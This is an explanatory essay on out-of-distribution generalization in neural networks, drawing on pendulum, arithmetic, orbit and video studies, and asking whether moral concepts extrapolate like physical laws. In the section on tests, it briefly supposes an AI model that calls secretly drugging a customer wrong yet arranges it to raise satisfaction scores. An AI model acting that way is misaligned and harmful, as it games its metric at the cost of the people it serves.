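# Whether moral concepts generalize out of distribution like physical quantities do

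## What does it mean for a learned concept to generalize to new cases?

A learned concept generalizes when a model applies it successfully to cases that its training examples did not include. This is easy to measure when a model predicts a sum or the swing of a pendulum, because anyone can check the answer. Developers now also want language models to tell harm from help, and honesty from deceit, in situations that nobody wrote down in advance. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, point out that such models already give moral advice and act as agents on people's behalf. Whether moral concepts generalize as physical quantities do is a question about morality as well as about how networks learn.

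### Fitting a function to examples

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training starts from pairs, each an input x with the answer y that belongs to it. The network computes an answer for every input, and the training program measures the error and shifts the weights a little to reduce it. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, an early study of networks that learn physics, use the mean squared error:

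E = (1/N) Σ (ψ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here ψ is the function the network computes and N is the number of examples. The formula uses only these examples, so two functions that agree on all N of them get the same score, even if they differ on other inputs.

Many functions will always fit the same training examples. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) calls extrapolation an ill-posed problem because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the training range. Holding back some examples as a check does not help much if they come from the same range as the rest. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that in medical imaging, language processing and genomics, one training procedure can yield many predictors that score equally well on held-back data but behave very differently in use.

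When several functions fit the examples, a learner's choice among them depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some of those functions over others. The word "bias" here doesn't imply a defect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, explain the idea through the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. An algorithm can only be good for some collection of functions, and its inductive bias consists of the functions it tends to learn from limited data.

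*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines out-of-distribution performance as performance on test data from a different distribution than the training data, and notes that features which predicted well in training may become irrelevant or misleading on such data. Taken literally, this definition covers trivial changes, such as a new coat of paint on the pendulum. A more useful definition counts a case as out of distribution only when it differs from the training cases in a way that matters to the task.

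Extrapolation means giving answers outside the range of the training cases, but specialists disagree about where that range ends. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) defines it as the region the training inputs come from, and contrasts this with a rival definition that uses their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains them all. If a learner is trained on swings under 5 degrees and over 60, predicting a 30-degree swing is extrapolation under the first definition but interpolation under the second.

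### The pendulum

The equation of a simple pendulum, as *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) gives it, is

d²θ/dt² + (g/ℓ) sin θ = 0

where θ is the angle from the vertical, g the acceleration due to gravity and ℓ the length of the pendulum. The sine makes the equation awkward to solve, so for small swings physicists replace sin θ with θ itself, in radians. At 5 degrees the two differ by about 0.13%. At 30 degrees the difference is 4.7%, and at 60 degrees about 21%. With the bob balanced straight up, at 180 degrees, gravity no longer pulls it to either side, while the small-angle rule gives a stronger pull than at any smaller angle.

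In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how reliably any method can choose between two candidate laws using only data from inside the training range, such as data from small swings. If the root-mean-square gap between the candidates in that range is ε, and the learner has n measurements with noise σ, then any method's chance of choosing correctly is at most Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) for at least one of the two laws, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

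With 1,000 measurements spread evenly between −5 and 5 degrees and noise of 0.01, the gap ε is about 0.00004 and the limit is about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. Reaching 95% would take more than 600,000 measurements. If the swings go out to 60 degrees, ten measurements are normally enough. Small-angle measurements can therefore distinguish the two laws in principle, but they provide very little evidence compared with measurements at larger angles.

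A network's predictions beyond 5 degrees depend largely on the units it is built from. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that the predictions of such networks turn into straight lines almost as soon as they leave the training range. For a pendulum, that is roughly the small-angle rule. Dakhmouche and Gorji prove that networks built from S-shaped units (tanh or sigmoid) approach a constant instead, so they don't bend back down as the sine does either.

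A network can extrapolate badly even when its training data are good enough to identify the right function. Martius and Lampert trained networks on 1,000 noisy pendulum states with angles between −2 and 2 radians, a range wide enough to identify the sine, and tested them out to 4 radians. An ordinary tanh network had an error of 0.014 inside the training range and 0.364 in the widest test region. A network with sine, cosine and multiplication units had errors of 0.010 and 0.016, and they read the correct formula off its weights. This advantage depended on having units that matched the physics. When they put the pendulum on a moving cart, the equations involved division, and the special network had no division unit. The two networks then did about equally badly far from the training range (0.180 and 0.195).

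Aguilar and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the form of its input. They trained it to reproduce sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With plain x as input, its error was 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it. With sin x and cos x as inputs, its error was 0.3% both inside and outside. Supplying sin x gives the network the answer, so the information about what happens outside the range came from the researchers, since the examples did not contain it.

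A good representation is not always enough for a model to generalize. The same team trained models on 1,881 real planets that orbit close to their stars and tested them on 481 that orbit further out. Kepler's third law becomes a straight line in logarithms, and a linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.8%. A flexible network given the same logarithms had an error of 60.9%.

### Satisfaction and informed choice

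Suppose an assistant does ordinary service work, such as booking trips, settling bills and correcting documents. Two rules could describe what it ought to do: "do what people report being satisfied with" and "do what they would choose if informed". A customer who gets a refund she was owed is satisfied and would have chosen the refund if informed, so her case fits both rules, as do ten thousand others like it.

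Now suppose a drug can produce satisfaction. The customer would refuse it if she knew what it did, but after taking it she would report being delighted. The satisfaction rule favors giving it to her, and the informed-choice rule forbids it. As with the pendulum, the rules agree on cases like the examples but can disagree on other cases, and a learner's inductive bias determines which rule it follows.

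The difference between θ and sin θ has a definite size at every angle, but nobody has a comparable scale for how far a moral case about a drug is from one about a refund. "Outside the training range" therefore has no settled meaning for moral cases until someone specifies which differences between them matter.

Ordinary service work does contain small disagreements between the two rules, comparable to the 0.13% for the pendulum, since some customers are happy with a wrong answer and others resent good advice. Pendulum measurements favor the true law, however small the difference, and more measurements favor it more strongly. But if the training labels are satisfaction ratings, the disagreements all favor the satisfaction rule, because that rule describes what the ratings record. A developer who wanted the informed-choice rule would then get further from it by collecting more ratings.

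Examples from just outside the training range may help in choosing a representation. Aguilar and colleagues compared four candidate representations of a sine curve and, using a small set of such examples, picked the right one in every trial. With cross-validation, the standard method of testing on held-back parts of the training data, they picked it 81.3% of the time. The moral equivalent might be cases of flattery, sedatives or compulsive games, where satisfaction and informed choice begin to diverge. Someone would still have to label those cases, and philosophers dispute what makes an answer to a new moral question correct.

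### What a test can measure

Claims that a model "has" a moral concept rest on quite different kinds of test.

Some researchers study a model's activations, the numerical values its units take as it processes a text. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something about the text from these activations, such as whether a story involves a lie. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Vafa and colleagues note that one set of activations may support several descriptions of the same situation, and a standard probe cannot distinguish which of them the model relies on.

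Their own method uses fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. They take a model that predicts planetary orbits, fine-tune it on a few examples in which the answer is the gravitational force, and look at the forces it predicts in the remaining cases. If the model had a Newtonian world model (an internal representation of the states and laws behind the data), its predictions should tend toward the correct forces.

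A simpler approach, and the most common one in research on moral concepts, is to describe a case and ask for a verdict. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, all but one test verdicts.

The remaining option is to give the model a task and observe what it does. A model may correctly state that drugging a customer without her consent is wrong, and still arrange it when its task is to raise satisfaction scores. Snoswell and colleagues separate the ability to understand moral concepts from the ability to act on them, and judge that current language models are much better at the first than the second. Probes and verdicts provide evidence about whether a model has a concept, but only its actions can show whether the concept governs its behavior. This distinction isn't visible in the pendulum network because the network only makes predictions.

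Moral tests are also harder to score. A computer can work out the right answers to arithmetic and physics tests, for any sum or angle, however far from the training range, but moral tests usually rely on human labels. In the same survey, 52 of the 69 papers score models against some reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that predicting how people answer mathematics questions would not make a system competent at mathematics, and that the same is true of moral judgments. The objection is strongest for unfamiliar cases, because if people label those wrongly, a model that copies the labels is also wrong but still gets full marks.

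Some test designers no longer require a single correct verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) grades reasoning instead, on the view that moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning across its 1,000 scenarios. To check the scoring, experts also wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the scenarios. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. This suggests the scoring is fair, but it also means that a high score doesn't show which conclusion is right, which would not be true of any physics test.

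### Three readings of "like physical quantities"

Saying that moral concepts generalize like physical quantities can mean that they carry over *equally accurately*, with scores on moral cases falling no faster than scores on physical cases as the cases get stranger. Experiments can test this reading most directly, but they need a way to match moral and physical cases by how strange they are, and the moral scores are only as reliable as their labels.

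Generalizing can also mean being accurate *by the same mechanism*, so that a model would judge the drug case through a general rule, much as the special network handled large swings through a sine. Accuracy does not guarantee this. On one of their harder formulas, Martius and Lampert found that their network had learned a different expression from the true one. It was a close approximation across the whole test region, but there was no reason to expect it to hold beyond that. The mechanism matters when people have to trust a model in cases that no test has covered. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a 2026 *Nature* paper by its researcher May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argues that proof of moral competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

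Or it can mean that moral questions have *an equally definite right answer*. The pull on a pendulum at 60 degrees has one particular value, whether or not anyone has measured it. This reading concerns morality more than networks, and no benchmark score could establish it. It affects the other two readings, because if the drug case had no single right answer, a model could not get it right or wrong, and there would be no true rule for the model's mechanism to match.

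## How far do networks carry arithmetic beyond the numbers they trained on?

Addition is one of the easiest subjects for testing whether a network has learned a rule that holds beyond its examples, because a computer can check sums of any length. As with the pendulum, the examples also fit other rules, such as the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus" function, which matches addition for small numbers but not for larger ones. But researchers can examine the inner workings of a small network to see how it reaches its answers.

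### Adding on a clock

Much of this work concerns modular addition, in which the count starts again after the highest number, as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the design behind most language models) to add on a clock with 113 positions. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

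At first the network only memorized the training pairs. Its accuracy on them soon reached 100%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights that the network was now turning the numbers into angles and adding the angles.

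The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle:

cos 270° = 0, sin 270° = −1

cos 150° = −0.87, sin 150° = 0.5

It then combines them with the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

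The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, or two o'clock. Wrapping past 12 needs no separate step, because 420° and 60° point in the same direction.

To give an answer, the network scores every number on the clock by the cosine of the gap between its angle and 60°. Two o'clock scores 1, but one o'clock and three o'clock still score 0.87, so a small error could tip the result. The network avoids this by doing the same calculation at several speeds and adding up the scores. At 150° per hour, for example, neighboring hours land far apart:

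| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The network with 113 positions used five speeds. Nanda and colleagues found that removing those five from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else improved its performance slightly.

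Both a memorized table and the angle method fit the training pairs, so which one the networks ended up using depended on inductive bias. Here that bias came from weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller during training and so favors the angle method, since it needs smaller weights than the table. The angle method developed between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while test accuracy hardly moved, and the memorized answers faded after that. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never grokked.

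Other networks learn related methods. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a transformer learns multiplication on a clock by turning it into addition. On a clock with 7 positions, 2 is the same as 3² and 4 is the same as 3⁴, so 2 × 4 becomes 3⁶, and the network only has to add the exponents 2 and 4. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the trigonometric method in an image generator that does addition in pictures. Networks don't always learn this method, though. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier researchers got different circuits on the same task when they changed the training settings.

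None of this is extrapolation. The network of Nanda and colleagues has 113 input slots, one for each number, and no slot for a larger number. Each number came first in about 34 of the training pairs. The network filled gaps in a table whose rows and columns had all appeared in training. That is impressive with 70% of the table missing, but it doesn't show what happens with numbers outside the table.

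### Helixes and heuristics

Language models that learn addition from ordinary text also represent numbers on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three mid-sized models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the activations for a number a follow a "generalized helix" described by nine quantities: a itself, plus the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The numbers 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 because they share a last digit, but they differ on the circle with period 100 and along the straight line that tracks a.

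A probe can find a pattern that a model doesn't use, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this one. In a problem such as 12 + 25, they replaced the activations for 12 with values that stand for 34 and measured how much the score of the answer 59 rose. In GPT-J, the model's own activations for the substituted number raised the score by 8.34 on average. Values computed from the nine-part helix raised it by 7.21, those from a general-purpose compression of the activations by 6.13, and those from a polynomial by 3.09. Erasing the helix from the activations damaged addition about as much as erasing the activations altogether.

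GPT-J then appears to add by rotation, as the clock network does. Its attention heads, the parts that move information between words, copy both helixes to the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helixes, but they conjecture that it uses the trigonometric identities.

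Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, and concluded that they use no single algorithm. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron that fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron computes the answer, 158, but their combined effect gives it the highest score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

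They also tested this causally. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce correct answers, and 91% of these matched a recognizable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems they should help with from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Switching off neurons from several heuristics relevant to a given problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons.

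The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that fires when the answer ends in 8 is a heuristic, but it is also what a network would use to read the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J follow the periods of the helix, and a model of the neurons built from those periods kept about 75% of their performance. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only one part of a more complicated mechanism. The accounts still differ on whether the whole mechanism is one procedure or a collection of separate rules. The same question comes up about models that predict planetary orbits.

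For extrapolation, that dispute matters less than the range of numbers involved. Neither mechanism explains how a network could add numbers much longer than any it was trained on. The longest period in the helix is 100, and GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100. A neuron that favors answers between 150 and 180 does not help produce a 20-digit answer. Both teams tested only numbers that the models read as a single unit of text, and both expect that models which read numbers digit by digit may work differently.

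### The column method

Children learn a method of addition that works on numbers longer than any they practiced with. To add 58 and 67, they add 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1, then add 5, 6 and the carried 1. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 different column problems, and short sums cover all of them. A 1,000-digit sum is far outside the training range, but every column in it is familiar. A network that has learned the column step only has to keep its place and repeat the step enough times, whereas one that has learned patterns in whole sums has no method for the longer sum.

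Researchers train networks on short numbers and test whether they can do arithmetic on longer ones, an ability called length generalization. They mostly train small networks from scratch, so that they know exactly which sums each network has seen.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, suspected that transformers have more trouble tracking the positions of digits than adding them. They wrote every number with its units digit first and gave each digit a marker for its position, so that the hundreds digits of both numbers had the same marker. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, their models reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums, where an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports the same result as 97.9%. The models could add numbers six times as long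 as those in training, compared with 2.5 times for the best earlier models.

The models had to learn each marker, so they couldn't use one for the 90th digit if it never appeared in training. McLeish and colleagues therefore started the numbering at a random point during training, so that a 20-digit number might have the markers 71 to 90. With starting points of up to about 100, training covered markers for some 120 digits, and the models could handle numbers up to roughly that length. As with the network that received sin x instead of x, the researchers had supplied something that the short examples lacked.

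Lee objects that markers of this kind are made by hand for one task and that performance collapses when the pattern they mark changes. Lee's own method, in which the network learns positions from the data, generalized from 10-digit sums to sums of over 30 digits. Sorting results from McLeish and colleagues give the objection some support. They trained models to sort up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, then tested them on up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. The best model sorted fewer than 5% of these lists correctly.

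### Repeating the step

The longest extrapolation comes from models with a tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies recurrent models, which read a text one piece at a time and keep a memory of fixed size. The paper proves that without a tool, such a model must eventually fail at tasks like addition, because the number of possible answers grows with the length of the sum while the memory has a limited number of states.

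They then let the models issue commands to move a pointer one place left or right, or to read the digit under it. The training texts demonstrated long addition with these commands, step by step, on numbers of up to 5 digits. Two recurrent designs, Mamba and LSTM, then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. Transformers trained on the same demonstrations failed to extrapolate.

A likely reason is that the recurrent model repeats the same task at every column, with a fixed-size memory that has to hold little more than the carry and the current step. A transformer attends to the whole record of its work, which on a 1,000-digit sum is far longer than any in its training data. Multiplication by two-digit numbers shows the same contrast. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, Mamba still had perfect accuracy at 1,000 digits, while the Pythia transformer's accuracy had fallen to 12% at 14 digits.

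The demonstrations in these experiments spelled out the column method, so the networks did not discover it themselves. When Malach and colleagues took away the tool or the written steps, the models extrapolated little or not at all. Even with both, the models did less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Mamba, trained on up to 8 disks, solved 49% of puzzles with 12 disks in the best of ten training runs.

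Training on parts of the column method can help too. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sums of up to 16 digits, which then failed on longer sums. They trained other models on the same sums plus two related tasks of up to 32 digits, one adding each column without the carries and the other only marking where carries occurred. The best of these models could add numbers of close to 32 digits, although they had never seen a complete sum of that length. Training on 32-digit subtraction also helped. Copying out one of two long numbers did not, so the longer task has to use steps that addition also needs, rather than just show the model longer inputs.

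Chance has a surprisingly large effect on how far a network extrapolates. Cai and colleagues repeated each experiment from five random starting points with the same data, and the results varied noticeably. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in looped transformers, which apply one block of layers repeatedly and so seem well suited to repeating the same step for each column of a sum. Kuo and colleagues trained 32 of these networks for each setting on binary sums of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Among networks that did about equally well on short sums, some stayed accurate far beyond the training range while others failed just outside it.

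Accuracy on longer sums depended on how many times the block ran during training. With one pass per digit, the networks got about 14% of the longer sums right on average. When the networks learned when to stop, this rose to 39%, and results varied much less from run to run. Learned stopping also made results more consistent on a simple copying task, but the networks extrapolated less well, with accuracy at the best stopping point falling from 68.7% to 43.2%.

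A network whose design lets it repeat the column step therefore won't necessarily learn that step in training, and a test on short sums won't show which networks have. Even in arithmetic, networks extrapolate only if the longer problem breaks down into steps that training covered, the network learned those steps rather than a shortcut, and the architecture or a tool lets it repeat them without losing its place. Nobody has shown that unfamiliar moral cases break down into a small set of familiar steps the way long sums do.

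### Proofs that a program can check

The strongest current systems can do new kinds of mathematics as well as longer calculations. OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture is a famous problem about how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to hard optimization problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

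The proof came with a version for Lean, a proof checker. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. It applies the same rules to a textbook exercise and to a theorem unlike any in the model's training data. A model that works with a checker can make many failed attempts without harm, because the checker rejects them. A proof that passes is correct however the model arrived at it, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they had in mind.

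Unlike a set of held-back examples, a proof checker needs no answer key, so it can certify results that no person has reached. A similar checker for moral verdicts would need premises and rules of inference that people on both sides of a moral dispute accept, and nobody has written those down.

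## Do networks that predict motion learn the physical laws behind it?

In the arithmetic experiments, the training data included the numbers and the answer, and sometimes the intermediate steps. A network that learns to predict motion has less information, because its data include where objects have been but not mass or force. If it still learns the states and laws that produce the motion, it has a world model, and it should be able to answer questions about the objects that it wasn't trained on.

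Planets make a good test because astronomers could predict their motion before they knew the law behind it. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between masses, and his law also applies to tides and falling apples.

### Predicting orbits and tracking states

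Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. The data listed the planets' positions at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next positions. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

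The researchers define a world model as a set of states plus a rule that assigns every input to a state. Their "inductive bias probe" tests whether such a network relies on those states when it learns something new, by fine-tuning it on many small tasks and comparing the answers.

The simplest example is a counter that moves along a line of five positions, starting from the first. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave it on the second position, so they lead to the same state. The researchers take a network trained on such sequences, label each position 0 or 1 at random, and fine-tune the network on 100 labeled sequences. They do this with 100 different random labelings. A network that tracks the position should always give those two sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are. This leads to two measures:

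respecting state = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Both scores are necessary, because a network that outputs 0 for every input respects states perfectly but distinguishes none of them. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model's score.

They also used the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same network without training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on games did help when the researchers fine-tuned both networks to judge which color had more pieces. The network trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, and the other 75.4%.

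The networks' training task required little more than identifying legal moves, and they seem to treat different boards as the same when those boards allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the resulting board still allowed the correct set of moves.

### Five laws of gravity

A solar system's state consists of its planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small tasks whose answers depended on this state in a simple way, and compared it with an "oracle", a model that received the true state. The network often gave similar answers for very different states, and its answers often differed when the states were nearly identical.

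They then ran the force test described earlier. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true force vectors in our own solar system, the network's predictions for the remaining positions were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. This method searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, with m₁ and m₂ for the two masses and r for the distance:

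| Source of the forces | Formula for the force (up to a constant) |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, so under them the pull on a planet would be the same however far it was from its sun. The network probably doesn't contain five such laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, the formula will reflect chance features of the sample. The test was fair, because the same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Training on a simpler world with only two bodies of similar mass didn't yield Newton's law either. The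 search then returned m₁/eʳ, in which the force at least weakens with distance.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models had to estimate the values for the other moments, and most of their estimates were poor. Newton's law appears many times in such models' training data, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied.

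### Three missing assumptions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reused this setup and traced the failure to three assumptions that the network lacked.

One is spatial smoothness, which means that the network should represent nearby points similarly. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Each word starts out as a random list of numbers (its embedding), so at first the network has no information about which bins are neighbors. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the positions back from the trained network's embeddings and got an R² of about 0.86. The embeddings had captured the rough layout of space but not the detail, and a circular orbit broke up into four clouds of points. A network can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent positions accurately.

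Smaller experiments on simple waves showed how much the number of bins matters. With D training examples and V bins, the error in the map of positions was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

so doubling the number of bins takes a little more than twice the data to get an equally good map. Giving the network plain coordinates instead of bins avoids the problem.

Plain coordinates also make predictions of long orbits unstable. The network has to use its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every data size they tried.

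The network now predicted orbits well, but still in Kepler's way. To make it learn Newton's forces, Liu and colleagues had to add temporal locality, the assumption that the next position depends only on the immediate past. They did this by cutting the network's context, the number of past positions it takes as input, from 100 to 2.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

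r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path toward the sun, and the acceleration a(t) depends only on where the planet is now. Two neighboring points reveal very little about the shape of an orbit, so the easiest way to predict the next point is to calculate the bend. With 100 points, the network can instead fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along the curve. Linear probes of the activations gave these R² values:

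| What the probe reads | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

This result has limits. If a network predicts accurately from two positions, the force is nearly the difference between its prediction and a straight line, so we should expect a probe to find it. Liu and colleagues also gave every orbit the same central mass. In the original data the stars' masses varied tenfold, and a context of two would have been too short because a star's mass can't be worked out from two positions. The people who chose a context of two already knew the form of the law.

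### Why prediction favored the ellipse

The network with the long context predicted motion more accurately than the one with the short context, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise, which affects a curve fitted to 100 points less than a force calculated from two. A developer who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses.

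The original network didn't need to learn forces to predict its orbit data either. Vafa and colleagues left out the small pulls between planets, so every simulated orbit was an exact ellipse, and Kepler's description predicted it as well as Newton's. Newton's law has an advantage only on other questions, such as how strong the force is or what happens when two large bodies pass close to each other.

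So a compact law generated all the data, but learning to predict the data did not lead the network to that law. The same could happen with morality. Suppose a few principles lie behind people's moral judgments, and a network learns to predict those judgments almost perfectly. It might have learned only patterns that follow from the principles, as ellipses follow from the law of gravity. Or, as with the merged Othello boards, it might have kept only the distinctions that affect the judgments in its training data. Such a network could fail on new kinds of moral questions.

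If a network does not find a compact moral law, that is also poor evidence that none exists, since the orbit network missed a law that does exist. Physicists could detect that failure because they knew the law and could compare the network's forces with it, but there is no agreed moral law for such a comparison.

### Straight lines outside the training range

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism, rather than the curve, could handle situations strictly outside its training data. An earlier result suggests that this is not guaranteed. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* found that networks with ReLU units continue in straight lines. Each unit switches on or off at a threshold, and an input moving outward from the origin in a fixed direction crosses each threshold at most once. After the last crossing, the network's output is a sum of straight lines, which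 is itself a straight line.

By that argument, the output only has to become straight eventually. For very wide two-layer networks, the paper proves that the slope approaches a constant at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. In experiments, straight lines also fit the predictions of deeper networks, with an R² above 0.99. Gravity weakens along a 1/r² curve. If a network continues that curve as a falling straight line, it will eventually predict a negative force, which would push planets away from the sun. Transformers are more complicated than the networks in the proof, so this is a reason to be cautious about Liu and colleagues' conjecture, but it doesn't refute it.

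The paper also shows when straight lines are good enough. If the true function is itself linear and the training examples cover every direction from the origin, the network can extrapolate correctly. To use this for gravity, the researchers gave a network that models several bodies a new input for each pair:

m · (x₂ − x₁) / |x₂ − x₁|³

Here m is the mass of the second body and x₁ and x₂ are the two positions. The network could have calculated this input from its other inputs, but now it only had to add and scale. It extrapolated much better to unfamiliar masses and distances. But the new input is Newton's law up to a constant, so the researchers had supplied the answer, as they had with the sin x input.

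### Physics in generated video

Video generators are a more general test, because they have to predict whole scenes. Kang, Yue and colleagues trained such models on simple simulations of balls that moved at constant speed, collided or fell (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). For constant motion within the training range, the largest model's average error in speed was 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from the measuring method. For sizes and speeds outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

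The models seemed to copy the most similar training video. In one experiment, they were trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions. When the first frames of a test showed a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned around and went left. In another, the training videos contained red balls and blue squares, and the test began with a red square. The square turned into a ball in all 1,400 tests of this kind. The models matched cases by color first, then size, then speed, then shape. Color has no effect on how an object moves, so the similarity they relied on had little to do with physics.

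Networks did much better on new combinations of familiar things. Kang and colleagues built scenes from eight kinds of object, four at a time, which allows 70 combinations. When a network had trained on 6 combinations, human raters judged 67% of its videos of unseen combinations physically wrong. When it had trained on 60, they judged only 10% wrong. The total number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the contrast resembles the one in arithmetic, where networks can do longer sums if every step is familiar.

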